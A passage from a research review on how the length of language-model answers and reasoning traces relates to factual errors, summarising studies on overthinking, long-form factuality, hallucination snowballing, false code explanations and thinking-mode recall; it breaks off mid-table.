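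Reply length is also hard to use as a warning sign on simple questions because errors on them are rare. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 simple questions right and the user rechecks the ten longest replies. Even if both wrong answers are among those ten, the other eight are false alarms.

### An early guess that clashes with the reasoning

The more even spread of next-token probabilities on S1-Bench suggested that a model can be uncertain even on questions it labels easy. To explain this, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a rough guess, or *internal bias*, when it reads a question, and keeps checking if its reasoning then leads to a different answer. When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", DeepSeek R1 leaned towards 2, correctly counted 3, and then kept expressing doubt about the result.

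To find the guess, the researchers made the model answer 64 times without reasoning. They compared these direct answers with the one it gave after reasoning, and split the questions into halves with smaller and larger differences. Across three models, the traces in the half with larger differences were 21 to 43 per cent longer on letter counting in Chinese, logic puzzles and AIME 2024. The models took about equally long to reach a first answer regardless of the difference, which suggests that the questions needed similar amounts of work. Letter counting is easy for people but not for these models. R1's most common direct answer was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent after reasoning.

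In the first of two interventions, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model had written an answer in its trace, then let it continue. The text after that first answer became 31 to 53 per cent shorter. Whole responses shrank by 7 to 29 per cent, because the reasoning before the first answer stayed the same. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, although the rise on AIME 2025, from 37 to 47 per cent, amounts to three questions.

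This shows that access to the question causes part of the extra checking, but not that the early guess matters, because deleting the question also removes the facts that any real check would need. A person who could no longer see an exam question would also check less, whatever their first guess was.

Comparing the two halves suggests that the guess plays a larger role. On letter counting, responses averaged 935 tokens when the guess was close to the final answer and 1,229 when it wasn't. Deleting the question reduced these averages to 727 and 838. If the first answer came after about 245 tokens in both halves, which was the overall average, the deletion shortened the later text by 30 per cent in the first half and 40 per cent in the second. The deletion therefore had more effect when the guess and the final answer were further apart, but it also removed much of the later text when they differed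 little or not at all.

The second intervention is better evidence because it keeps the question the same and changes the guess. The researchers trained the model on 50 paraphrases of a statement about a word's letter count, then asked it about that word. For comparison, they trained it on statements about other words.

| Statements in training | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong count for the tested word | 455 | 83.4 |
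| Wrong counts for other words | 356 | 89.5 |
| Right count for the tested word | 412 | 76.6 |
| Right counts for other words | 601 | 67.0 |

The first two rows cover questions where the model's guess was originally close to its final answer, and the last two cover those where it was furthest away. Memorising the answer could explain the drop from 601 to 412 tokens, since the model would have less to work out, but not why a false statement about the tested word made responses 28 per cent longer.

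The false statement also lowered accuracy by six points. A wrong belief can therefore cause both a longer response and an error on the same question, without the length causing the error. The experiment covers one model and one kind of question, but it shows that holding the question fixed doesn't remove every shared cause of length and error.

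## Why longer explanations contain more false statements

Most of the studies so far scored only the final answer, but a biography or an explanation can contain dozens of statements, and any of them can be false.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer responses are less accurate by checking GPT-4o's responses statement by statement. They gave the model short prompts such as "Tell me a bio of [name]" and changed only the requested length, from about 100 to 500 words. The prompts covered 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and 140 other subjects such as the Hendra virus.

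### Checking a text fact by fact

Their checking program works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. "Harrison Ford is an American actor", for example, contains his nationality and his profession.
2. Another model compares each fact with a Wikipedia page and decides whether the page supports it.
3. If the page doesn't support a fact, a model rewrites it so that it makes sense alone. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" needs the film's title.
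4. The program runs one Google search for the rewritten fact, and a model compares it with the top five results. If they don't support it either, the fact counts as an error.

The program agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89 per cent of 786 facts, compared with 70 and 84 per cent for two earlier methods. Some of its mistakes may involve true details that are hard to find online, and a long biography probably contains more such details than a short one. Part of any fall in measured precision could therefore come from errors in the checking.

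*Beyond Precision* (2026) points out that factual precision also does not measure what a text omits. A biography consisting only of "Harrison Ford is an actor" would score 100 per cent.

### A small fall in precision and a large rise in errors

For biographies, factual precision fell from 94.5 per cent at about 100 words to 92.2 per cent at 200 and 90.5 per cent at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1 per cent at 100 words to 96.9 per cent at 500.

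A longer text also contains more statements, so the number of false ones rises by more than these small falls suggest. The table is based on an assumed 12 statements per 100 words and counts every unsupported statement as false.

| Text | Facts (assumed) | Factual precision (%) | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography, 100 words | 12 | 94.5 | 0.7 |
| Biography, 200 words | 24 | 92.2 | 1.9 |
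| Biography, 500 words | 60 | 90.5 | 5.7 |
| Other subject, 100 words | 12 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Other subject, 500 words | 60 | 96.9 | 1.9 |

The 500-word biography has more than eight times as many false statements as the 100-word one, although its precision is only four percentage points lower. Even if precision had stayed at 94.5 per cent, its 60 facts would include 3.3 false ones. The fall in precision adds 2.4. About half of the increase therefore comes from stating more facts.

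The long biography also has about 54 true statements, compared with 11 in the short one. The extra true statements may justify the five extra false ones for a reader who wants a full life story, but they are of little use to someone who only wanted to know what the person did for a living.

### Three explanations for the fall

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes of the fall in precision. The first is error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to later ones. The second is long context, in which a model becomes less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. The third is the exhaustion of reliable facts, in which a model states its most reliable facts first and then has only less reliable ones left.

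If errors propagate, they should cluster. In GPT-4o's biographies, the correlation between an error in one fact and an error in the next was only about 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Errors in facts further apart were not significantly correlated. The result for GPT-3.5 was similar, and the correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.18.

The researchers also introduced errors into the opening sentence of each biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. This lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.1 to 83.0 per cent. The precision of the second sentence barely changed, from 92.0 to 91.5 per cent, and that of everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8 to 91.2 per cent.

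To test the effect of long context, the researchers asked for a section of 100 to 500 words on a person's early life, followed by 200 words on the person's career. They scored only the career section, and its precision was 92.5 per cent after about 100 words of early life and 92.3 per cent after about 400. When the first section was about personal life instead, precision rose slightly as that section got longer.

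To test exhaustion, Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split equally between two. For early life and career, precision was 86.0 per cent when each text kept to one topic and 88.3 per cent when it covered both. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5 and 85.4 per cent. Because the texts were equally long, the amount of preceding text can't explain the difference. This result and the weak effects in the other experiments led them to favour exhaustion.

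The two-topic comparison implies that accuracy falls markedly within a topic. If the first 200 words are 88 per cent accurate and all 400 are 86 per cent accurate, the second 200 must be about 84 per cent accurate. In the general biographies, precision instead dropped early and then levelled off. Based on the table, about 5 per cent of the facts in the first hundred words are false, 10 per cent of those in the second hundred, and hardly more in the rest. These estimates assume that a long biography starts with much the same facts as a short one. The decline may level off because a model that is free to write about a person's whole life can move to a new topic when it runs short of facts.

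The evidence for exhaustion is indirect, because the researchers couldn't observe GPT-4o's knowledge, and one of their examples fits this explanation poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, which is wrong. The 100-word version gave the start date as February 2010. The model could evidently produce a better date, so it had not run out of knowledge about his appointment.

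Other models also get some facts right in short answers but wrong in long ones. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reports a test in which 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered 3,000 factual questions, once separately and once in groups of five on the same topic. All but the two smallest models were more accurate when the questions came separately. The models answered about a quarter of the questions correctly in only one format, usually the separate one.

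In the five-part answers, accuracy fell from 51 per cent for the first fact requested to 30 per cent for the fifth. After three mistakes in a row, the models were right only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when no mistake came just before. These runs of mistakes are weak evidence that one error causes the next, because half of the topics came from little-read Wikipedia pages, and a model that gets three facts wrong about an obscure subject will probably get the fourth wrong anyway. The comparison of the two formats is better evidence because it uses the same facts. It suggests that small models, at least, lose accuracy when they have to handle several requests at once, even if the text before GPT-4o's career sections did not make those sections less accurate.

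### When a wrong answer needs defending

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that a model can make a false claim to support an earlier mistake, even when it can recognise that claim as false on its own. They call this *hallucination snowballing*. For example, when asked whether 9677 is a prime number, GPT-4 incorrectly answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no.

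"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time, and when that answer was wrong, they always justified it. In separate conversations, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own false claims in these justifications, and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent of its own.

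GPT-4 answered only 17 per cent of the questions correctly, but that figure is a poor measure of its general ability. Every number in the first set was prime, and the right answer in the other two sets was always no. A model biased towards the wrong answer would therefore fail nearly every question in a set, though this problem doesn't affect the recognition rates.

Snowballing and the planted-error experiment are compatible because their mistakes affect the later text differently. If a model says that 9677 is not prime, it needs to give a factor to justify that answer, and any factor it gives will be false because 9677 is prime. A wrong birth date for Harrison Ford has almost no effect on what the model needs to say about his films. Most statements in a biography are similarly independent, so an error rarely spreads beyond the next fact. Errors are more likely to spread in an explanation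 because its purpose is to support the answer.

Models also make fewer errors when the reasoning comes before the answer. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10 per cent of the prime questions and at most 30 per cent of the flight questions. Snowballing still occurred, and nearly all of GPT-4's remaining errors followed from an earlier false step.

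### Short inputs leave gaps to fill

A short source text can also leave a model with too few facts. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) tested models that rewrote doctors' replies to patients to make the replies more empathetic. When the original reply had fewer than 200 characters, the new version contained between 1.45 and 1.90 times as many facts. When the original had more than 600 characters, the number of facts hardly changed. The models seem to have treated brief replies as incomplete. To give an invented example, "Your scan was clear" might become "Your scan was clear, so the infection has gone", although the doctor never mentioned an infection.

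Most of the models were 12 to 23 percentage points less precise on short replies than on long ones. Mistral's precision dropped the most, from 88 per cent on long replies to 65 per cent on short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 90 and 95 per cent at every length, although it also added a good deal to short replies. Models therefore tend to elaborate on short inputs, but whether the additions are false depends on the model.

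A similar pattern appears when a model answers questions from documents that a search program has retrieved. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared concise and verbose answers, using GPT-5.1 to judge how well the documents supported them. Concise answers scored higher. The link between length and unsupported material was strongest on SQuAD v2, where the expected answer is usually a short phrase from a passage. After a statistical adjustment for length, the verbose answers scored higher. They had fewer unsupported claims than their length would predict, but the adjustment does not change how many of those claims a user reads.

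### Explanations of short programs

Short computer programs are useful for testing explanations because researchers can run them to see what they do. In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 60 programs for six beginners' exercises, then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a total of 399 multiple-choice questions about them. Each prompt asked for an answer and an explanation. GPT-3.5 got 69 per cent right and GPT-4 got 88 per cent.

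In one program, a loop (a set of instructions that repeats) starts on line 4 and ends on line 7. When asked for the last line inside the loop, GPT-4 chose line 6. Its explanation listed line 7 as part of the loop but then gave line 6 as the end.

The researchers found that 14 of GPT-4's 47 wrong replies contained a false explanation made to justify the wrong answer, compared with only 3 of GPT-3.5's 122. GPT-4 may have done this more often because it nearly always gave its answer first, while GPT-3.5 mixed answers and explanations. In a small informal test, asking for an explanation of each option before the answer seemed to help, which fits the snowballing account. The count of 14 is approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately when they first sorted the errors.

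Lehtinen and colleagues analysed only the wrong answers, but a right answer can also come with a false explanation. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) had experts read models' explanations of what 479 LiveCodeBench programs would output. An explanation counted as flawed if it didn't correctly describe how the program reached its result. The table shows six of the nine models.

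| Model | Right outputs (%) | Right outputs with a flawed explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 38.6 | 55.1 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 32.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion) | 62.6 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder (30 billion) | 50.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 0.2 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 date from late 2025 and may have seen these LiveCodeBench programs in training, since the benchmark came out in 2024. To check how well the models understood the programs, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska rewrote them without changing what they do. One rewrite, which moved the last iterations of a loop outside it, cut Gemini 3's score from 100 to 30 per cent. This drop is weaker evidence of shallow understanding than it looks, because all nine models, good and bad, kept between 24 and 33 per cent of their original scores. Scores would fall by the same proportion if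 only about 30 per cent of the programs had a suitable loop and the rest counted as failures.

Newly written questions reduce the problem of earlier exposure. For *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) had Claude Fable 5 write 60 questions about what short programs do, each based on a common beginner's mistake. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered all 60 correctly. They scored between 93 and 100 per cent on 27 questions that had no answer options and also required a brief explanation. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, scored 83 per cent with options and 63 per cent without. Yeltekin scored only the answers, not the explanations, but an explanation of a correct answer does not have to justify a wrong one. On beginners' programs, this kind of false explanation is therefore now mainly a problem of small models.

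The reasoning models of 2025 still made errors on harder programs. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 427 programs. The models predicted the result correctly 85 to 98 per cent of the time, and hallucination was one of nine kinds of error in the incorrect traces.

Some of the extra text that models write about programs is unrequested but not false. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) reports that when students' exercises called for a program in one style, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash often added a second version in another style and a long explanation of why the style matters. Most of the nine models tested were weaker at explaining concepts, and students can't check an explanation by running it.

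### Do readers notice the errors?

Longer explanations can make readers more confident in an answer without making them better at judging whether it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. Each person saw 40 answers and estimated how likely each was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

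Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. They rated a right answer higher than a wrong one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The questions were hard, and few readers knew enough to judge the answers themselves. The models also wrote each explanation after choosing an answer, so when they chose a wrong answer, they wrote an explanation defending it.

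*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a less regular pattern with a newer model, GPT-5. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems, each with the model's reply, and asked whether the reply was correct. They divided the replies, which were 42 to 150 words long, into three groups by length. Eight replies were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning before it. The table gives the estimated share of correct judgements.

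| GPT-5's reply | Short (%) | Medium (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 24.5 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| Right | 71.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |

Participants caught about half of the errors in medium-length replies and fewer than half in short and long ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a medium length gives readers enough reasoning to examine without overwhelming them. But there were only seven wrong replies across the three groups, or just over two per group, so a single obvious mistake could have produced the advantage. The margins of error are also wide, at 36 to 71 per cent for medium replies and 17 to 49 per cent for long ones.

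The errors in the study were also unusually visible, because each false conclusion contradicted the reasoning just above it. Some participants noticed the sudden switch. A false date in a biography usually doesn't contradict the text around it, so readers would probably find it harder to catch.

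## Simple factual questions with thinking switched on and off

Longer answers usually contain more false statements, but a longer reasoning trace can make a short factual answer more accurate, because writing before answering may help a model recall the fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this in *Thinking to Recall*. They tested three models from 2025 with thinking on and off: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Qwen3-32B.

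Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of the SimpleQA set of short factual questions. One is about the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. The other half came from EntityQuestions and followed four patterns, such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

Nearly all of these questions need only one fact, which makes them a fair test of recall. A thinking trace can help with a mathematics problem by storing intermediate results, but these questions leave almost nothing to work out. The model has the same stored knowledge in both modes, so any gain from thinking should come from better access to that knowledge. Although the questions are simple in form, most do not meet this report's criterion for a simple question, because Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 20.6 per cent of SimpleQA-Verified correctly without thinking.

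### Any right answer in many attempts

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question in each mode and used a measure called *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, the estimate for that question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For a question with 5 right answers out of 100, pass@1 is 5 per cent, pass@10 is about 42 per cent and pass@100 is 100 per cent. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a high k shows whether the model can produce the right answer at all.

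Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gain often grew with k. It nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of k. The researchers conclude that thinking lets models produce correct answers that they effectively could not produce without it. Thinking did not help measurably more on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps, although there were too few of these to rule out a moderate difference.

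Their summary measure barely reflects what a user sees. It averages the relative gain over every number of attempts, k, from 1 to 100 and weights each gain by k, so results for 71 or more attempts get more than half the weight, while the result for a single attempt gets 1/5,050 of it.

### Meaningless text and related facts

To find out why thinking helps, the researchers replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. They attribute the gain to the extra computation each token gives the model before it answers, regardless of the token's content. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain doesn't come only from being in thinking mode. On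 SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

With its real traces, the model scored about 27.9 and 56.9 per cent. Filler therefore produced most of the improvement in first answers, although the comparison is rough because these two scores exclude a few questions. Over many attempts, filler never matched real traces, which suggests that the traces' content matters too.

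Gekhman and colleagues tested the content of the thinking traces by extracting the facts from each one. They removed facts that repeated the question or gave away the answer, then supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. This short list recovered most of the pass@k gain and worked much better than filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions with thinking on, replacing the trace with the list gave results that matched the full trace with far fewer tokens. They call this effect *factual priming*, meaning that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall.

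One example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, the model named Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when it was given the list without the tenth king. When it was given filler instead, it named the seventh king. This is a doubtful example of priming, since writing out nine kings in order is close to working out the answer step by step. The EntityQuestions results are better evidence because questions such as who wrote a book have no such sequence to work through.

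### False facts in the trace

A model can also prime itself with false facts. The researchers checked the extracted facts with a version of Gemini that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of traces containing only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of traces containing at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

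Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces with false facts to clean traces on the same question. They fitted a line to the accuracy of traces with false facts plotted against that of clean traces. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. They interpret a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts lower accuracy. But chance variation in the clean traces' accuracy pulls the slope below 1 even if false facts have no effect. With ten traces of each kind per question, the minimum they allowed, and true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the slope would be about 0.83. Many questions probably had more traces, which would make this effect smaller. False facts probably lower accuracy somewhat, but the slopes don't show by how much.

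Keeping only the traces with correct facts would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent. This has limited practical use, because anyone who can search the web to check the facts could look up the answer instead.

### Stored facts and missing facts

Thinking can help a model answer a factual question only if the model has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and having it supply the missing part without thinking. They tested recall by asking four questions without the passage, two in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). A model passed the recall test only if most of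 its answers to each question were right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of the facts they did not seem to have stored.

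Thinking raised recall most for rare facts. In Gemini 3 Pro, recall rose by 20.1 percentage points for stored facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and by 11.3 points for those from the most-visited fifth. But recall of rare facts also had more room to improve, since the model recalled only 63.3 per cent of them without thinking, compared with 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Missed rare facts were still harder to recover, as thinking recovered about 55 per cent of them and 73 per cent of the missed popular ones.

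Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, give a mathematical reason why thinking cannot supply a missing fact. All three also worked on the biography experiments with GPT-4o. Everything in a trace comes from the model and the question, so the trace cannot contain more information about the answer than they do. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model holds an amount of information I about the right one, then

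probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) ÷ log m.

If a question has 1,000 possible answers and the model has no information about which is right, it must be wrong at least 90 per cent of the time, however long it reasons. Declining to answer counts as an error here. Calderon and colleagues tried to measure how often models lack the information, which cannot be worked out from this bound.

More reasoning can improve a model's accuracy when it has a search tool. On 200 hard research questions, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent when it could search. Without search, nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its rate of false answers by more than ten percentage points.

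### Right answers that thinking overturned

Most users see one answer, so accuracy on the first answer matters more to them than pass@100. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that thinking raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA from 45.2 to 60.1 per cent. Its traces averaged only 94 tokens, so the gain did not require long reasoning. However, Ma and Hewitt switched thinking off by forcing an empty trace, which may have made the model's direct answers unusually poor.

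Thinking can raise a model's average accuracy while turning some of its right answers into wrong ones. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3's answers to each TriviaQA question with thinking on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.74 per cent of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 7.50 per cent, so overall accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent.

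They call the second kind of change *thinking-induced hallucination*. Asked which country administers Christmas Island, the model correctly answered Australia with thinking off. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. This resembles harmful overthinking, except that the evidence that the model could answer correctly comes from a separate reply, not from cutting the same reasoning trace short.

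Larger models lost a smaller share of their right answers with thinking switched on. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, lost about 22 per cent, and the 32-billion-parameter one lost about 10 per cent.

Some of these reversals must be due to chance, because models pick tokens partly at random. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, with or without thinking. A quarter of the time, it will be right without thinking and wrong with it. If 30 per cent of questions were like this, chance alone would change 7.5 per cent of all answers from right to wrong and another 7.5 per cent from wrong to right. Running the non-thinking mode twice would show how many reversals occur without any thinking.

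The evidence for the net gain is stronger. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, also tested Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA with thinking on and off. Thinking raised its accuracy from 61.1 to 65.1 per cent, almost exactly the change that Wang and colleagues found. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only from 5.8 to 6.7 per cent. Yao and colleagues also found that several reasoning models were less accurate than the models they were built from. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.2 per cent, and the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it scored 47.2. That drop came from the extra training, so it doesn't show what happens when a user switches thinking on.

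### From "I don't know" to a wrong answer

These accuracy figures don't distinguish wrong answers from refusals to guess, but Zhao and colleagues counted the two separately. They told most of their 14 models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". The table shows results for four models on SimpleQA. For GPT-5, "off" means its minimal setting, which produced no reasoning tokens.

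| Model | Thinking | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Right when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | off | 20.1 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | on | 41.4 | 14.9 | 43.7 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 12.6 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 22.4 | 48.1 | 29.5 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 23.0 | 37.5 | 39.5 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 25.9 | 46.3 | 27.8 | 36 |
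| Qwen3-8B | off | 3.8 | 77.1 | 19.1 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 3.3 | 30.0 | 66.7 | 10 |

Thinking improved GPT-5's results on every measure. Qwen3-8B recalled no more facts with thinking on, but it declined to answer far more often, which removed most of its false answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many more questions and got about the same share of them right, so its right and wrong answers both increased. Sonnet 4 shows a similar pattern, but its prompts did not tell it to decline when unsure, and its thinking-mode prompt also told it to use its full budget of thinking tokens.

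Once thinking was on, more thinking seldom improved accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of false answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points from its low to its high effort setting, and 95 per cent of the new false answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. In one trace, the model first suggested that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005", then wrote that it was fairly sure of that year, which was wrong. More thinking reduced the rate of false answers from xAI's Grok-3 mini by 4.4 percentage points, but the model declined 93 per cent of the questions it no longer answered falsely.

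Zhao and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which the model invents details that support its first idea. As evidence, they report that GPT-OSS-20B's wrong answers first appeared 46 per cent of the way through the trace at low effort and 17 per cent at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens at high effort. In both settings, most of the trace came after the wrong answer and did not correct it.

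### Three counts of the same answers

The favourable and unfavourable studies largely count different things. Imagine that a model answers 100 questions in both modes, with these results:

| Without thinking | With thinking | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 28 |
| right | wrong | 2 |
| wrong | right | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | 6 |
| declined | right | 8 |
| declined | wrong | 22 |
| declined | declined | 30 |

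Three studies could correctly report different effects of thinking from these results. A study of first answers would report that thinking helps, because accuracy rises from 30 to 40 per cent. A study that allows refusals would report that thinking triples hallucination, because false answers rise from 10 to 30 per cent. A study of reversals would report that two right answers became wrong.

Pass@k is the most favourable count, because one lucky guess is enough and a wrong answer scores zero, the same as a refusal. Many attempts raise a guesser's score, as repeated cuts in a trace do. Picking at random from 20 names gives a 99 per cent chance of at least one right answer in a hundred attempts. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem in EntityQuestions by choosing patterns with many possible answers. They also found gains in first answers, which repeated guessing can't explain.

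Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in both their study and the one by Zhao and colleagues, and the results are compatible. Thinking raised its first-answer accuracy by about 7 points in one and 10 in the other, on two versions of SimpleQA. Only the second study shows the accompanying 19-point rise in false answers. Some of the apparent improvement in recall may therefore come from the model answering more often. But a model with no information about an obscure fact would rarely guess it correctly, so the new correct answers suggest that the model had stored something useful.

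Whether thinking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the invented example, thinking adds ten right answers and twenty wrong ones, so it helps overall only if a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini 2.5 Flash's real figures give nearly the same threshold. Thinking may therefore suit someone trying to remember a film title, but not someone checking a medicine dose.

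### Questions about things that do not exist

Recall can't help a model answer a question about something that doesn't exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 nonexistent subjects, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real names. They kept only names with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The table shows how often models treated invented terms as real or gave information about them. The first three rows are reasoning models. DeepSeek trained its model in the table on R1's outputs.

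| Model | Does it exist? (%) | What does it mean? (%) | When did it originate? (%) | Where? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

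GPT-OSS-20B rarely said that an invented term existed when asked directly. But when a question assumed that the term existed, the model usually accepted the assumption at low reasoning effort, much as models accepted false assumptions in Phare.

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. The table supports this only in part, since Gemma 3 did worse than either reasoning model, and none of the comparisons tests the same model with thinking on and off. GPT-OSS-20B did better at medium effort than at low, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more reasoning always produces more hallucination. But at medium effort many traces hit the token limit before reaching an answer, and the researchers counted only finished replies, so the missing ones could have changed the result.

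The questions about meaning are also a little unfair. "Levamisole dermatitis" is one of the invented terms, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could reasonably guess what the phrase would mean. Inventing a place or date of origin is a clearer failure.

A correct refusal can still include non-factual elaboration. Qwen3-8B replied that it knew of no well-documented Delta Air train crash, then falsely claimed that a derailment had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Jung and Gonen examined 64 refusals by hand and found false information in 17 per cent of them.

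### When the facts are in the prompt

Thinking can also introduce errors when the model has nothing to recall. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as any claim that contradicts a fully specified world. One of its worlds is a grid containing objects, doors, fire and floods. Perceptual questions are about what is in view, and causal questions are about what would happen after certain actions.

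| Model | Perceptual errors, thinking off (%) | Perceptual errors, thinking on (%) | Causal errors, thinking off (%) | Causal errors, thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 20.1 | 25.2 |

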